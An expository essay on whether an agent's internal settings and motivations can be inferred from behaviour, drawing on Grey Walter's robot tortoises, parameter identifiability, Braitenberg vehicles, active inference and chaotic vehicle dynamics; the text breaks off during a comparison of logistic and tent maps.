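# Can an agent's internal settings and motivations be inferred from its behaviour alone?

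## The question and the terms it needs

Researchers in robotics, animal behaviour and artificial intelligence all face the problem of working out what goes on inside an agent from what it does. The observer is whoever or whatever attempts this. The observer has a record of the agent's behaviour, which is everything that shows from outside, such as movements, choices and text. The observer may want to infer the agent's settings (also called parameters), which are the values and connections that shape its behaviour, such as a gain, a threshold or a wire. Or the observer may want to infer the agent's motivation, which is whatever inside it makes it favour some outcomes over others. A goal is an outcome that the agent favours.

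In 1949 W. Grey Walter, a physiologist in Bristol, showed the press Elmer and Elsie, two small robots that would repeatedly approach a lamp. He called them tortoises. Each had a photoelectric cell, two valves, and two motors, one to drive and one to steer. Boden's *Grey Walter's Anticipatory Tortoises* gives the rules that link light to movement. In the dark, the drive motor runs at half speed and the steering motor at full speed, so the robot loops about the floor. Moderate light stops the steering motor and runs the drive motor at full speed, so the robot heads for the light. Strong light restarts the steering motor at half speed, and the robot swerves away.

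In surviving long-exposure photographs, candles on the robots' backs trace their paths. One shows Elsie driving up to a lamp and then circling it at a distance. A manuscript from Walter's institute describes this as a search for "optima rather than maxima", which would mean that Elsie seeks moderate light. Holland (2003), in *The first biologically inspired robots*, re-examined the photograph and found that it cannot establish this. The robot stops approaching the lamp if the light gets too strong, but also if it drifts off line and loses the light, after which it starts looping again. Both leave the same kind of track, so Elsie may have circled the lamp only because it kept losing the light, without ever turning away from the brightness.

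The candle line is a path, which is a curve without timing. A trajectory also includes the timing, which might have helped here because, under Boden's rules, the drive motor runs at full speed in a swerve and at half speed in a search. But the only known film of the pair is a BBC newsreel. Part of it runs at double speed, and Holland thinks somebody almost certainly disabled the steering for the final shot to make Elsie go straight to its hutch.

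### Running the map backwards

An agent can be thought of as a map from its settings, starting state and surroundings to its behaviour. Someone who knows Walter's circuit diagram, Elsie's starting position and where the lamp is can work out roughly what Elsie will do. An observer has to work backwards from the behaviour to the settings, which is difficult because several different inputs may lead to the same behaviour.

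Biologists who fit equations to cells have the same job and have made the idea exact. Wieland, Hauber and colleagues (2021), in *On structural and practical identifiability*, write the system as

$$\dot{x} = f(x, p, u), \qquad y = g(x, p, t)$$

where $x$ is the internal state, $p$ the list of settings, $u$ the stimulus from outside and $y$ what the instruments record. Usually $y$ has fewer components than $x$, because much of the inside goes unmeasured. A single setting $p_i$ is identifiable if

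$$y(p) = y(p') \;\Rightarrow\; p_i = p'_i.$$

A setting can be inferred from behaviour alone if any two complete lists of settings that give it different values produce observably different behaviour.

Inferring internal settings from behaviour can fail even when there are only two of them. Suppose a robot's light sensor multiplies the brightness $L$ by $a$, and its motor multiplies the sensor's signal by $b$, so that the robot's speed is $a \times b \times L$. Robots with $(a, b) = (2, 3)$ and $(1, 6)$ both move at speed 6 in front of a lamp of brightness 1 and at speed 24 in front of a lamp of brightness 4. Trying other lamps or watching for longer will not distinguish them, because their speed depends only on the product of $a$ and $b$. Every pair whose product is 6 belongs to the same equivalence class, the set of all internal arrangements that produce the same observed behaviour. An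 observer can therefore learn the product exactly but cannot determine either factor.

Identification can fail to different degrees. *Structural and practical identifiability analysis in bioengineering* gives three simple examples. If the output is $2a$, then $a$ has one solution. If the output is $2a^2$, then $a$ has two solutions, one positive and one negative, and a little outside knowledge, such as that gains are positive, may be enough to choose between them. If the output is $a + b$, infinitely many pairs of values fit.

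Whether the robot's settings are identifiable depends on what the observer measures as well as on the robot. *Persistence-infectivity trade-offs in environmentally transmitted pathogens change population-level disease dynamics* (2018) makes the same point about disease models, where settings that cannot be separated using one output may be separable using another. If the imaginary robot had a bulb on its shell that glowed in proportion to the sensor's signal, the observer could work out $a$, and then $b$. Elsie had a roughly similar bulb, a headlamp that went out during a run at a light and came on again when the steering restarted. An observer could tell from it when a run ended but not why, because the lamp was on during both a search and a swerve.

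### In principle and in practice

The $a \times b$ case fails in principle because the two robots behave alike under every test. Richard Bellman and Karl Åström introduced the term for the property missing here, structural identifiability. According to *Employing Observability Rank Conditions for Taking into Account Experimental Information a priori*, the analysis of this property places no limit on the amount or precision of the data, and the answer is yes or no. A failure in practice comes from too little data or too much noise. The result is then quantitative, typically a confidence interval, and the problem is that the interval is too wide to be useful.

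The distinction matters because the remedies differ. More informative data may fix a failure in practice, but *Observability and Structural Identifiability of Nonlinear Biological Systems* (2018) explains that they won't fix a failure in principle unless they include a new kind of output, like the bulb.

Wieland and colleagues recommend a test that can usually distinguish a failure in principle from a failure in practice. The analyst holds one setting fixed, refits all the others, and measures how badly the best fit misses the data, then repeats this, moving the setting a little each time. If the setting is identifiable, the misfit rises on both sides of the best value, which gives a finite interval. If the misfit is the same at every value, the other settings are compensating for every change, and the failure is in principle. In a typical failure in practice, the misfit rises on one side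 but levels off on the other before it is large enough to exclude any values there.

A good fit alone is poor evidence that the inferred settings are correct. *Calibration of ionic and cellular cardiac electrophysiology models* demonstrates this with a 12-setting model of one electrical current in heart cells. The data were synthetic, so the true settings were known. Repeated fitting from different starting guesses, all within a factor of about 1.5 of the true values, gave 45 sets of settings. All 45 fit the data about as well as possible, but they differed substantially from one another.

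### Settings, motivations, predictions

An observer may want to infer an agent's settings, infer its motivations, or only predict what it will do in a new environment. Success at one of these aims doesn't guarantee success at another.

A model can predict a system's behaviour accurately even when the system's settings remain largely unknown. In *Predictive power of non-identifiable models*, Grabowski, Nałęcz-Jawecki and Lipniacki (2023) simulated a chain of four biochemical steps with nine unknown settings. They stimulated it with an on–off signal and fitted the model to noisy measurements of the last step only. The fitted model accurately predicted that step under two very different patterns of stimulation, although each setting could still vary by a factor of about 100. The fit had determined only one combination of the nine settings, which was enough to predict the last step, but the predictions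 for the other three steps were too broad to be of much use.

The two imaginary robots show when an observer needs to know the individual settings. Suppose the sensor's signal cannot rise above 10. Up to brightness 5, an observer who knows only that $a \times b = 6$ predicts both robots perfectly. At brightness 10, the $(2, 3)$ robot's signal has reached its limit and it moves at speed 30, while the $(1, 6)$ robot moves at 60. Above brightness 5, knowing the product is no longer enough, because speed can depend on $a$ and $b$ separately.

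Knowing an agent's motivation doesn't guarantee that an observer can predict its behaviour either. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, Google DeepMind, 2025) gives the example of an AI system that chooses between two treatments. The observer knows that the system aims to make an outcome score as high as possible on average, and that it has learned exactly what each treatment does to ordinary patients. The observer can see these effects too: treatment 1 succeeds 60% of the time and treatment 0 succeeds 40% of the time. Even so, the observer may still be unable to predict which treatment the system will choose for patients who also take a second drug that forces their blood pressure to a particular value.

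Bellot and colleagues describe two models of the world that the system might have, both consistent with every observation of the ordinary patients. For the new patients, the first model predicts a success rate of 80% for treatment 1 and 20% for treatment 0. The second predicts 40% for treatment 1 and 80% for treatment 0. The system's choice therefore depends on which model it has, and its past behaviour fits both. The models can disagree because patients who happened to have that blood pressure may differ in other ways from patients whom a drug has brought to it. Behaviour rules out neither treatment here, but it does rule out some choices in other cases, and Bellot and colleagues derive the exact condition for this.

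The remaining combination, settings without an agreed motivation, takes us back to Elsie. Walter put a lamp and a battery charger inside the robot's hutch. With a fresh battery the lamp was bright enough to make a tortoise swerve away. As the battery ran down, the gain of the amplifiers fell, the swerve no longer came on, and the robot could drive right up to the lamp and into the charger. The newsreel commentary described this as Elsie running home when its batteries began to fail. Anyone can read the mechanism off the circuit diagram, but whether a drop in gain deserves the name of hunger is a different sort of question, and the diagram doesn't answer it. (Holland also found no record that the full cycle of charging and leaving ever worked.)

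### Watching and intervening

*Grey Walter's Tortoises* (2015) reproduces a 1951 article by K. H. Fletcher that gives a different explanation of why a tortoise with a low battery would drive up to the lamp in its hutch. According to Walter, the steering motor receives no command to swerve, while Fletcher says it receives the command but the battery is too weak to turn it. The robot drives up to the lamp either way, so an observer can't tell from this behaviour alone which explanation is right.

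This is the limit of passive observation, which means watching without interfering. An intervention changes the agent's surroundings or inputs to see how it responds. For example, one could run the motors from a fresh battery while leaving the valves on the run-down one. The robot should then swerve away if Fletcher was right, or carry on into the hutch if Walter was right.

Before building the tortoises, Walter asked how many ways a creature with two brain cells could behave, and counted seven. Neither cell is active, A is active, B is active, both are active independently, A drives B, B drives A, or each drives the other. He thought that simple observation could identify the first four, but that identifying the last three required operating on the system. An onlooker can see two kinds of behaviour alternate but can't see which one is causing the other.

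The same problem arises with animals that swim towards light. A zebrafish larva could compare the brightness at its two eyes and turn to the brighter side, or it could compare the brightness now with the brightness a moment ago and keep going if the light is getting brighter. Near a real lamp both cues are present, so either strategy would get the fish there. Karpenko, Wolf and colleagues (2020), in *From behavior to circuit modeling of light-seeking navigation in zebrafish larvae*, separated the cues with a projector that followed each fish. As the fish turned, the difference between its eyes changed but the total light stayed constant, so it could not navigate by comparing brightness over time. About 77% of the larvae still oriented significantly towards the virtual lamp. An earlier experiment removed the difference between the eyes instead, and larvae still stayed inside a bright region.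 So larvae can use either cue, but we could not have learned this by watching them swim to a real lamp.

The choice of intervention matters as much as the decision to intervene. An observer who keeps the two capped robots in a dim room can watch for a year without learning anything about $a$ and $b$ separately, but can determine both by turning on one bright lamp. Grabowski and colleagues had a similar problem when they cut the "on" phase of their signal from four hours to one. Their predictions became vague, even with measurements of all four steps. Measuring only the last step under the longer signal gave much better predictions of that step.

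### Which agents are possible

All of these inferences start from a list of candidate explanations. The observer of the $a \times b$ robot assumed that speed is the product of two gains and the brightness. If the observer had allowed any mechanism, including one that copies an ordinary robot until next Tuesday and then behaves differently, no record of past behaviour would be enough to predict what the robot does next. Learning theory has a formal version of this result, in which even infinitely many examples may not reveal the rule that produced them if the class of possible rules is rich enough. When evidence fits two or more incompatible explanations, the problem is called underdetermination, and philosophers have based an argument about minds on it.

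In practice, researchers restrict the candidate explanations. In *inference of other's internal neural models from active observation*, one robot tries to infer the neural network that controls another, starting from a single trajectory and prompting the other robot to produce more. At first, the observing robot assumes that both networks have the same structure, so it only has to find the connection strengths. Bellot and colleagues assume that their agent is competent and picks what it believes to be the best option.

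A wrong restriction can make a model's predictions wrong without any warning sign. Grabowski and colleagues also fitted a two-step chain to data from their four-step chain. Its predictions were wrong, but their error bands were about as narrow as the correct model's, and more data could not have fixed the problem. They also fitted a model with two extra feedback loops and 11 settings instead of nine, which predicted as well as the correct model. This is only one simulated system, but it suggests that an observer who is unsure of the wiring should start with too many candidate connections rather than too few.

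## Two-wheeled light-seeking vehicles

In his 1984 book *Vehicles*, the neuroanatomist Valentino Braitenberg described machines even simpler than Elsie. He meant them as thought experiments, though many people have since built them. *Valentino Braitenberg* (Negrello, 2013) identifies an early precursor of the idea in a 1965 paper about how animals steer by a stimulus and about nerve fibres that cross from one side of the brain to the other. The four vehicles relevant here each have two light sensors at the front, two driven wheels at the back, and a wire from each sensor to one of the wheels. Because the vehicles have so few parts, an observer can list every possible wiring and work out exactly what can be inferred from the behaviour.

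The wires can run to the wheel on the same side, or they can cross. They can either excite the wheel, so that more light makes it turn faster, or inhibit it, so that more light makes it turn slower. Type 2a has uncrossed exciting wires, so a lamp on the left speeds up the left wheel and the vehicle turns right, away from the lamp. Type 2b has crossed exciting wires, so it turns towards the lamp and speeds up as it gets closer. Type 3a has uncrossed inhibiting wires, so a lamp on the left slows the left wheel, and the vehicle turns towards the lamp while slowing down. Type 3b has crossed inhibiting wires, so it turns away from the lamp and speeds up as it leaves.

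Braitenberg gave each type a motive, and teaching notes from the University of Sussex quote his descriptions. He described type 2a as a coward and type 2b as aggressive, hitting the lamp as if it wanted to destroy it. In his account, type 3a loves the lamp and stays close by, while type 3b is an explorer that likes the lamp but watches for a stronger one. He didn't mean these descriptions seriously, and reminded his readers that "there is nothing in these vehicles that we have not put in ourselves".

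Braitenberg wrote that both type 2 vehicles dislike the lamp and both type 3 vehicles like it, so he was going by whether a vehicle speeds up or slows down near the lamp, not which way it turns. Oddly, this means that 2b charges at something it dislikes and 3b leaves something it likes. An observer who took approach as the sign of liking would say instead that 2b and 3a like the lamp. That observer and Braitenberg would still agree about the wiring and everything the vehicles do.

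### Uphill analysis and downhill invention

Braitenberg called the general lesson he drew from his vehicles the "law of uphill analysis and downhill invention". According to *Braitenberg Vehicles*, a page that introduces a vehicle simulator, this means that guessing a machine's internal structure from its behaviour is much harder than creating a structure that produces that behaviour.

He had two reasons, one about failure in principle and the other about failure in practice. According to Quotewise, a site that collects quotations, he wrote that nobody can determine the hidden mechanism exactly without opening the box, even in theory, because many mechanisms always share the same behaviour. In the next sentence, quoted in *From Bricks to Brains* (Dawson, Dupuis and Wilson, 2010), he adds that analysis is harder anyway because it relies on induction, where one has to search for the way, while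 deduction follows a straight path.

For the four vehicles above, inferring the wiring from behaviour is almost as easy as building the vehicle. An observer can identify the wiring by checking whether the vehicle turns towards the lamp or away, and whether it speeds up or slows down near it. This works only because there are just four possible wirings. Braitenberg's Vehicle 4 allows the wheel speed to rise with the light up to some point and then fall, and there are endlessly many curves of that kind. These vehicles are also harder to design. According to the Sussex notes, the only way to find out what a vehicle with such a curve will do is to run it, so it is easy to build one that does something interesting, but less easy to build one that does what the designer wants.

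Dawson and colleagues describe a case where the law seems to have applied to real biology. Female crickets find a mate by following his song. They fail if the interval between syllables changes, and they can pick one singer out of several. Researchers had usually explained this with one mechanism for locating the song and others for analysing it. Barbara Webb and her colleagues built a robot with a circuit of four neurons, which only made it turn to the side the sound came from. Like the crickets, the robot did badly when the syllable interval changed, and it chose one loudspeaker when several were playing. The delays in its circuit happened to make it sensitive to the timing of the song.

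The robot showed that the behavioural evidence for a song analyser did not rule out a simpler mechanism. It didn't show that crickets lack a song analyser, since a cricket with one would pass the same tests. Shalizi, in *Hume on Wheels, or, One Must Imagine Frankenstein Happy*, a 1997 review of Braitenberg's book, takes the law to suggest that nature's mechanisms may not be too complicated to work out. That is a reason to try simple explanations first, but not to settle for the first one that fits.

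### The wheel equations

Let $v_L$ and $v_R$ be the speeds of the left and right wheels, and let $d$ be the axle width, which is the distance between them. The vehicle's speed $v$ and turning rate $\omega$ are

$$v = \frac{v_L + v_R}{2}, \qquad \omega = \frac{v_R - v_L}{d}.$$

A positive $\omega$ means a left turn, because the right wheel covers more ground and swings the body round.

Each wheel runs at a base speed, plus or minus a gain times the reading of the sensor wired to it. In this example, the base speed is 1, the gain is 0.5, and a lamp ahead and to the left gives a reading of 0.6 on the left sensor and 0.4 on the right. In type 2b, each sensor speeds up the wheel on the opposite side, so the left wheel runs at $1 + 0.5 \times 0.4 = 1.2$ and the right wheel at $1 + 0.5 \times 0.6 = 1.3$. In type 3a, each sensor slows the wheel on its own side, so the left wheel runs at $1 - 0.5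 \times 0.6 = 0.7$ and the right wheel at $1 - 0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.8$.

| Type | Wires | Left wheel | Right wheel | Speed | Turning rate | Braitenberg's motive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2a | uncrossed, exciting | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.25 | 0.1/d, away | fear |
| 2b | crossed, exciting | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.25 | 0.1/d, towards | aggression |
| 3a | uncrossed, inhibiting | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.75 | 0.1/d, towards | love |
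| 3b | crossed, inhibiting | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.75 | 0.1/d, away | exploration |

Types 2b and 3a turn towards the lamp at the same rate, so at that spot only speed separates "aggression" from "love", and only if the observer knows the base speed. A type 3a vehicle with a base speed of 1.5 has wheel speeds of $1.5 - 0.3 = 1.2$ and $1.5 - 0.2 = 1.3$, the same as the 2b. Dimming the lamp distinguishes them. If both sensor readings halve, the 2b slows from 1.25 to 1.125, and the 3a speeds up from 1.25 to 1.375. Watching the vehicle approach the lamp also works, because the light gets brighter along the way.

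An observer with only a path, like the candle traces of Elsie, sees neither $v$ nor $\omega$. What the path does give is how sharply the vehicle turns per unit of distance, which is $\omega / v$. Writing $v_0$ for the base speed, $g$ for the gain, $s_L$ and $s_R$ for the two readings and $\bar{s}$ for their average, we get

$$\left(\frac{\omega}{v}\right)_{2b} = \frac{1}{d} \cdot \frac{s_L - s_R}{v_0/g + \bar{s}}, \qquad \left(\frac{\omega}{v}\right)_{3a} = \frac{1}{d} \cdot \frac{s_L - s_R}{v_0/g - \bar{s}}.$$

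An observer can't tell the two types apart from a single bend. With the readings above, $\bar{s}$ is 0.5, so a 2b with $v_0/g = 1$ and a 3a with $v_0/g = 2$ both have 1.5 in the denominator and follow the same curve. The observer can tell them apart from a longer path if they know how bright the light was along it, because as $\bar{s}$ rises, the same difference between the sensors bends a 2b's path less and a 3a's path more.

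Rañó, in *Biologically Inspired Navigation Primitives*, analyses a more general vehicle, in which the wheel speed can be any smooth function $F$ of the brightness that always rises (type 2) or always falls (type 3) and never goes below zero. To a first approximation, the vehicle's speed is the value of $F$ midway between the sensors, and its turning rate is the sideways slope of $F$ multiplied by the ratio of the sensor spacing to the axle width. (Rañó also finds that the paths of type 2b are sensitive to the starting position, which is one feature of chaos.)

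Rañó points out that a type 3 vehicle comes to rest only if $F$ falls to zero at some brightness, which in the worked example happens at a reading of 2. If the lamp is too weak to produce that reading anywhere the vehicle goes, the 3a never stops, even though its wiring is unchanged, and an observer would not see the quiet admiration described as "love".

### Different vehicles, same behaviour

The gain in these equations is the product of a sensor gain and a motor gain, as in the $a \times b$ robot. A second wheel doesn't help separate them. If the two sensors have different gains, and so do the two motors, the observer can learn only two products, one for each wheel, which isn't enough to determine all four gains. As before, the observer can separate them by using a lamp bright enough to push a sensor to its limit, or by getting access to the signal between sensor and motor.

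The wheel speeds also depend on the lamp's brightness. Doubling the brightness and halving the vehicle's gain leaves the wheel speeds the same everywhere, so an observer who doesn't know the brightness can't find the gain. This is easy to fix because the lamp is outside the vehicle. The observer can measure the lamp's brightness with a light meter or replace it with a lamp of known brightness.

More surprisingly, the observer can't determine whether the wires excite or inhibit. Suppose a vehicle has sensors for darkness, which read 2 minus the brightness $L$, and crossed inhibiting wires. With a base speed of 2 and a gain of 0.5, each wheel runs at

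$$2 - 0.5\,(2 - L) = 1 + 0.5\,L,$$

which is the rule for the type 2b vehicle in the table. The two behave identically at every brightness up to 2. But crossed inhibiting wires are the wiring of type 3b, so by Braitenberg's naming the second vehicle is an explorer that likes the dark and keeps leaving it to look for somewhere darker, while the first is an aggressor that attacks lamps. No choice of lamps within that range will settle which it is. The earlier claim that two observations pick out the wiring was true only because Braitenberg's list includes no darkness sensors.

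If base speed and gain both double, both wheels run twice as fast at every point, so $v$ and $\omega$ double and $\omega/v$ stays the same. The vehicle follows the same path in half the time. In the example, the 2b's wheel speeds become 2.4 and 2.6, its speed becomes 2.5 and its turning rate becomes $0.2/d$, but the bend in the path is still $0.08/d$. Playing a film of the original vehicle at double speed, as in part of the newsreel of Elsie, would look the same to the observer. The observer can therefore learn the ratio of base speed to gain from the path alone, but not the value of either one.

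The common factor needn't be constant, since a weakening battery that slowed both wheels in the same proportion wouldn't change the path. Dimming the lamp doesn't distinguish the two vehicles either, because both switch to the same new path. Timing them with a clock would distinguish them immediately. A lamp that moves or flickers on a known schedule would also work, because the faster vehicle would get further before each change in the light.

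Some settings have no effect on behaviour until conditions change. According to lecture notes from Sarah Lawrence College, Vehicle 4 can have thresholds, so that a connection acts only when the signal passes a certain level. A hypothetical 2b with an added drive to flee when a sensor reads more than 5 would behave exactly like an ordinary 2b in a room where the reading never exceeds 2. An observer there couldn't learn that the drive exists, let alone find its threshold or strength. Braitenberg's own type 4a, in a passage quoted in the Sussex notes, might approach a source like a 2b, turn away when the light gets too strong, and then circle back. In a dim enough room it would only ever look aggressive.

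The observer can look for such a drive by using a brighter lamp, or by putting a second lamp beside the first so that their combined light passes a threshold that neither reaches alone. Either method can reveal any drive whose threshold lies below the new maximum brightness. To rule out drives with higher thresholds, the observer needs an assumption about the vehicle, such as a limit on what its sensors can register.

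A drive can also go unnoticed even when it is always active. Braitenberg's Vehicle 3c has sensors for light, temperature, oxygen and organic matter. In an evenly heated room, the temperature sensors add the same fixed amount to each wheel's speed, and an observer would count this as part of the base speed. The observer would need to introduce a heater to see the sensors' effect.

### Expectations instead of wires

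All these vehicles have rules that turn light into wheel speed. Baltieri and Buckley (2017), in *An active inference implementation of phototaxis*, produced the light-guided movement (phototaxis) of a 2b from a description that sounds completely different. Their description uses active inference, a theory from neuroscience in which an agent holds expectations about its own sensations and reduces any mismatch, either by changing the expectations to fit the sensations (perception) or by changing the world so that the sensations fit the expectations (action).

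Their simulated vehicle has two light sensors, plus a sensor on each motor that measures its speed. It holds an expectation for each of these four readings, and it also expects the speed of each motor to match the light on the opposite side. For the left light sensor and the right motor, the quantity that the vehicle reduces, called free energy, is

$$F = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\pi_l(\rho_l - \mu_l)^2 + \pi_w(\mu_m - \mu_l)^2 + \pi_m(\rho_m - \mu_m)^2\right]$$

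if we leave out terms that stay constant. (This $F$ has nothing to do with Rañó's.) Here $\rho_l$ is the light reading and $\rho_m$ the measured motor speed, and $\mu_l$ and $\mu_m$ are the expectations about them. Each $\pi$ is a precision, the inverse of a variance, which sets how much weight the vehicle gives to that mismatch.

The vehicle reaches the lamp if the precision of the light sensors is high, that of the link between light and motor is lower, and that of the motor sensors is much lower still. Under those conditions Baltieri and Buckley's equations simplify to

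$$\dot{\mu}_l \approx -k\pi_l(\mu_l - \rho_l), \qquad \dot{\mu}_m \approx -k\pi_w(\mu_m - \mu_l),$$

where $k$ is a learning rate. The expected light follows the sensor, the expected motor speed follows the expected light, and in the simulation the motor adopts the expected speed at once. When everything has settled, the right wheel's speed equals the left sensor's reading. This is a 2b with a base speed of 0 and a gain of 1.

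Baltieri and Buckley ran ten vehicles from random positions. The vehicles sped up near the lamp, and their trajectories resembled those of type 2b. Free energy fell to its minimum in less than a tenth of a second, while the vehicle took about two seconds to reach the light. The vehicle's expectations concern only the match between light and motor speed, so it had satisfied them long before it arrived. The model doesn't specify a lamp to reach or a brightness to attain, so an observer who inferred from the approach that the vehicle had the lamp as an explicit goal would be wrong.

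The vehicle's behaviour could also change without any alteration to its sensors or motors. Different expected relations between light and speed produced the coward, the lover and the explorer. Raising the precision of the motor sensors and lowering the precision of the link made the vehicle stop moving, even though its expectations about the light were still accurate. From outside, it looks like a vehicle with a cut wire or a flat battery.

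The active-inference vehicle differs in mechanism, not just vocabulary, from a 2b whose wires act instantly, and the difference should be observable. The two equations above are low-pass filters, which smooth out rapid changes. If someone switches off the lamp, the ordinary 2b drops to its base speed immediately, while the active-inference vehicle slows down gradually. Baltieri and Buckley report that, in preliminary comparisons, their vehicle coped better than standard ones with very noisy environments, and they attribute this to the filters. I expect the lag to be better evidence than the noise result, but an observer of a real vehicle would first have to rule out heavy wheels, which also take time to slow down.

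Adding two filters, with the same delays, to each wire of the ordinary 2b makes its equations the same as the simplified equations of the active-inference vehicle, so the two behave identically under any arrangement of lamps. They then differ only in what we call their parts, unless looking inside shows that the parts themselves differ. Baltieri and Buckley concede that one could deny that their vehicle has a model of its world in the full sense, since it can't predict its own sensory data. They reply that such a model should be judged by whether it lets the agent do its task, but the filtered 2b does the task just as well.

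An observer mostly can't infer the precisions themselves. In the model's equations, the learning rate $k$ and the precisions always appear multiplied together, so a vehicle with twice the learning rate and half the precisions behaves identically. An observer who measures the lag can learn the product, but not how "confident" the vehicle is. Even the products may be hard to estimate from ordinary trajectories, because quite different settings produce much the same behaviour. Baltieri and Buckley varied the average of each precision by up to 20%, and the vehicles still found the light.

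A richer model would be easier to detect. Baltieri and Buckley note that the usual approach would give the vehicle estimates of its own location and the lamp's. Such a vehicle, unlike theirs, could keep heading for the lamp after someone switched the lamp off. They also suggest giving the vehicle an expected brightness as a real target, which might make it keep a certain distance from the lamp.

That second addition could be harder to recognise from outside than it sounds, because an ordinary 3a can behave as if it had a target. In the worked example its wheels run at $1 - 0.5s$, where $s$ is the sensor reading, so facing the lamp it stops when both sensors read 2. If someone then dims the lamp, it moves closer until they read 2 again. The same rule can be written as

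$$1 - 0.5\,s = 0.5\,(2 - s),$$

which describes a vehicle that compares the light with a target of 2 and drives at a speed proportional to the shortfall. One engineer could build a circuit with a base speed and an inhibiting wire, and another could build one that stores the number 2 and subtracts. The two vehicles would respond identically to every lamp, and to find out which of them has a stored target the observer would have to look at the circuit.

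## A vehicle that moves chaotically

The type 2b vehicle, which Braitenberg called aggressive, can leave a track with no visible pattern even though nothing inside it is random. Rañó (2014) explained this in *The bio-inspired chaotic robot* by proving that the vehicle moves like a ball rolling without friction over hills and valleys. On some landscapes the ball moves chaotically, meaning that tiny differences in how it starts grow exponentially, so a 2b in matching surroundings must also move chaotically.

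### The vehicle as a rolling ball

The proof assumes that the vehicle moves in a bounded area and that the stimulus varies smoothly, is positive inside the area, and falls to zero at the walls and the edges of obstacles. The wheel speed $F$ rises with the stimulus and is zero where the stimulus is zero. The distance between the sensors equals the axle width.

Under the wheel equations, the vehicle's speed $v$ is then $F$, and its turning rate $\omega$ is the sideways slope of $F$. As the vehicle moves forward, $F$ changes beneath it, so its speed changes at a rate of $F$ times the forward slope of $F$. Turning at rate $\omega$ while moving at speed $v$ means accelerating sideways by $v\omega$, which is $F$ times the sideways slope. In both directions the acceleration is $F$ times the slope of $F$, so

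$$\mathbf{a} = F\,\nabla F = -\nabla V, \qquad V = -\tfrac{1}{2}F^2,$$

where $\nabla$ stands for the slope in the steepest direction. This is Newton's law for a ball of unit mass on a landscape of height $V$. Places with a strong stimulus are valleys, and the walls are high ground.

The ball's total energy is $\tfrac{1}{2}v^2 + V$, which is always zero because $v = F$. A real ball could start at any speed, but the vehicle's speed depends on where it is. It slows as it climbs towards a wall, then turns and speeds up again. Rañó shows that the vehicle can't leave the area and could come to rest only at a wall, facing straight towards or away from it. Any slight disturbance would set it moving again.

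The condition on the sensor spacing affects the timing more than the path. If the spacing is $k$ times the axle width, the path bends $k$ times as sharply per unit of distance. The path would bend just as sharply for a vehicle with sensor spacing equal to its axle width and a wheel speed of $F^k$, so both vehicles follow the path of a ball on a landscape of height $-\tfrac{1}{2}F^{2k}$. An observer who sees only the path therefore can't distinguish widely spaced sensors from a wheel speed that rises more steeply with the stimulus.

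Whether a 2b vehicle moves chaotically depends on the landscape as well as its wiring. A ball in a parabolic bowl moves regularly, while a ball bouncing around a flat table can move chaotically if the table has the right shape.

Rañó tested the idea on a real wheeled robot in a square arena 5.3 metres across. The stimulus was free floor area instead of light, and a laser scanner detected it on each side. With one square obstacle in the middle, the robot drove 27 laps around it, always in the same direction. Two obstacles at the midpoints of opposite walls gave the landscape two valleys, and the robot's track varied more but showed no clear sign of chaos.

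Rañó then left those two obstacles in place and shortened the scanner's range. The free area was now constant far from any object, so the robot drove straight until it came near one, then slowed and turned, much like a ball on a pool table. It ran for more than half an hour without any clear pattern. Only the scanner's range had changed between the two runs, but an observer comparing them might think somebody had added a random element.

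The proof shows that a 2b can be chaotic, but the experiments are weaker evidence that this robot moved chaotically. Rañó judged the tracks by eye and did not measure how fast nearby trajectories separated. Sensor noise and slipping wheels could also make a track irregular. A better test would restart the robot many times from almost the same position and check whether the gaps between runs grow exponentially.

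*Temporal changes in stimulus perception improve bio-inspired source seeking* (Pequeño-Zurro, Shaikh and Rañó, 2019) cites a simulation in which a chaotic vehicle covered an area better than random walks did. The random walks included Lévy walks, which mix many short moves with a few very long ones.

### The prediction horizon

The Lyapunov exponent $\lambda$ is the average exponential rate at which nearby trajectories separate. If two copies of a system start a tiny distance $\delta_0$ apart, the gap after time $t$ is roughly $\delta_0 e^{\lambda t}$, until the gap is about as large as the system's whole range. A system has one exponent for each of its variables. Silk, Kirk and colleagues (2011) explain in *Designing Attractive Models via Automated Identification of Chaotic and Oscillatory Dynamical Regimes* that the system settles to rest if the largest exponent is negative, oscillates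 steadily if it is zero, and is chaotic if it is positive.

The prediction horizon is the time until the error becomes too large to tolerate. If the largest acceptable error is $\Delta$, the horizon is

$$T \approx \frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\frac{\Delta}{\delta_0}.$$

The logistic map is a simple chaotic rule. It takes a number $x$ between 0 and 1 and produces the next one,

$$x' = r\,x\,(1 - x),$$

where $r$ is a setting. At $r = 4$ the exponent is $\ln 2$, so on average an error doubles at every step. Twenty doublings multiply it by about a million, so an error of one millionth reaches order one in about 20 steps. Measuring the starting value a thousand times more precisely gains only ten more steps.

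### Reading off the setting

None of this prevents an observer from finding $r$. Suppose the observer sees $x$ go from exactly 0.3 to exactly 0.84. Then

$$r = \frac{0.84}{0.3 \times 0.7} = 4.$$

If the observer misreads 0.3 as 0.31, the estimate becomes $0.84 / (0.31 \times 0.69)$, or about 3.93. The error in $r$ is less than 2% because chaos amplifies a misreading over many steps, and this estimate uses only one.

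Some steps give a more reliable estimate than others. Misreading 0.5 as 0.51 changes the estimate by less than 0.002, because $x(1-x)$ is almost flat there, but misreading 0.01 as 0.02 roughly halves the estimate. A chaotic robot visits the whole range on its own, so an observer can wait for a step that starts near 0.5.

Chaos can even make a setting easier to find. If two robots start from exactly the same $x$, one with $r = 4$ and the other with $r = 3.999999$, their values will clearly differ within a couple of dozen steps. An observer who knew the starting value exactly could determine $r$ more and more precisely by watching longer. In practice the observer knows the starting value only approximately, and an error in it grows just as fast as an error in $r$.

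### Left and right turns

Coarse observation can hide the rule completely. Suppose two robots each turn left when $x$ is below one half and right otherwise, and the observer records only the turns. The first robot updates $x$ by the logistic map at $r = 4$. The second uses the tent map, which doubles $x$ if it is below one half and otherwise replaces it with $2 - 2x$. A third robot has no $x$ and tosses a fair coin to choose each turn.

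Each map has a natural distribution, which gives the share of time that $x$ spends in each part of the range over a long run. This distribution is uniform for the tent map, while under the logistic map $x$ spends more time near 0 and 1. If each robot with a map starts at a value drawn at random from its map's natural distribution, all three robots turn left with probability one half at every step, whatever they did before.

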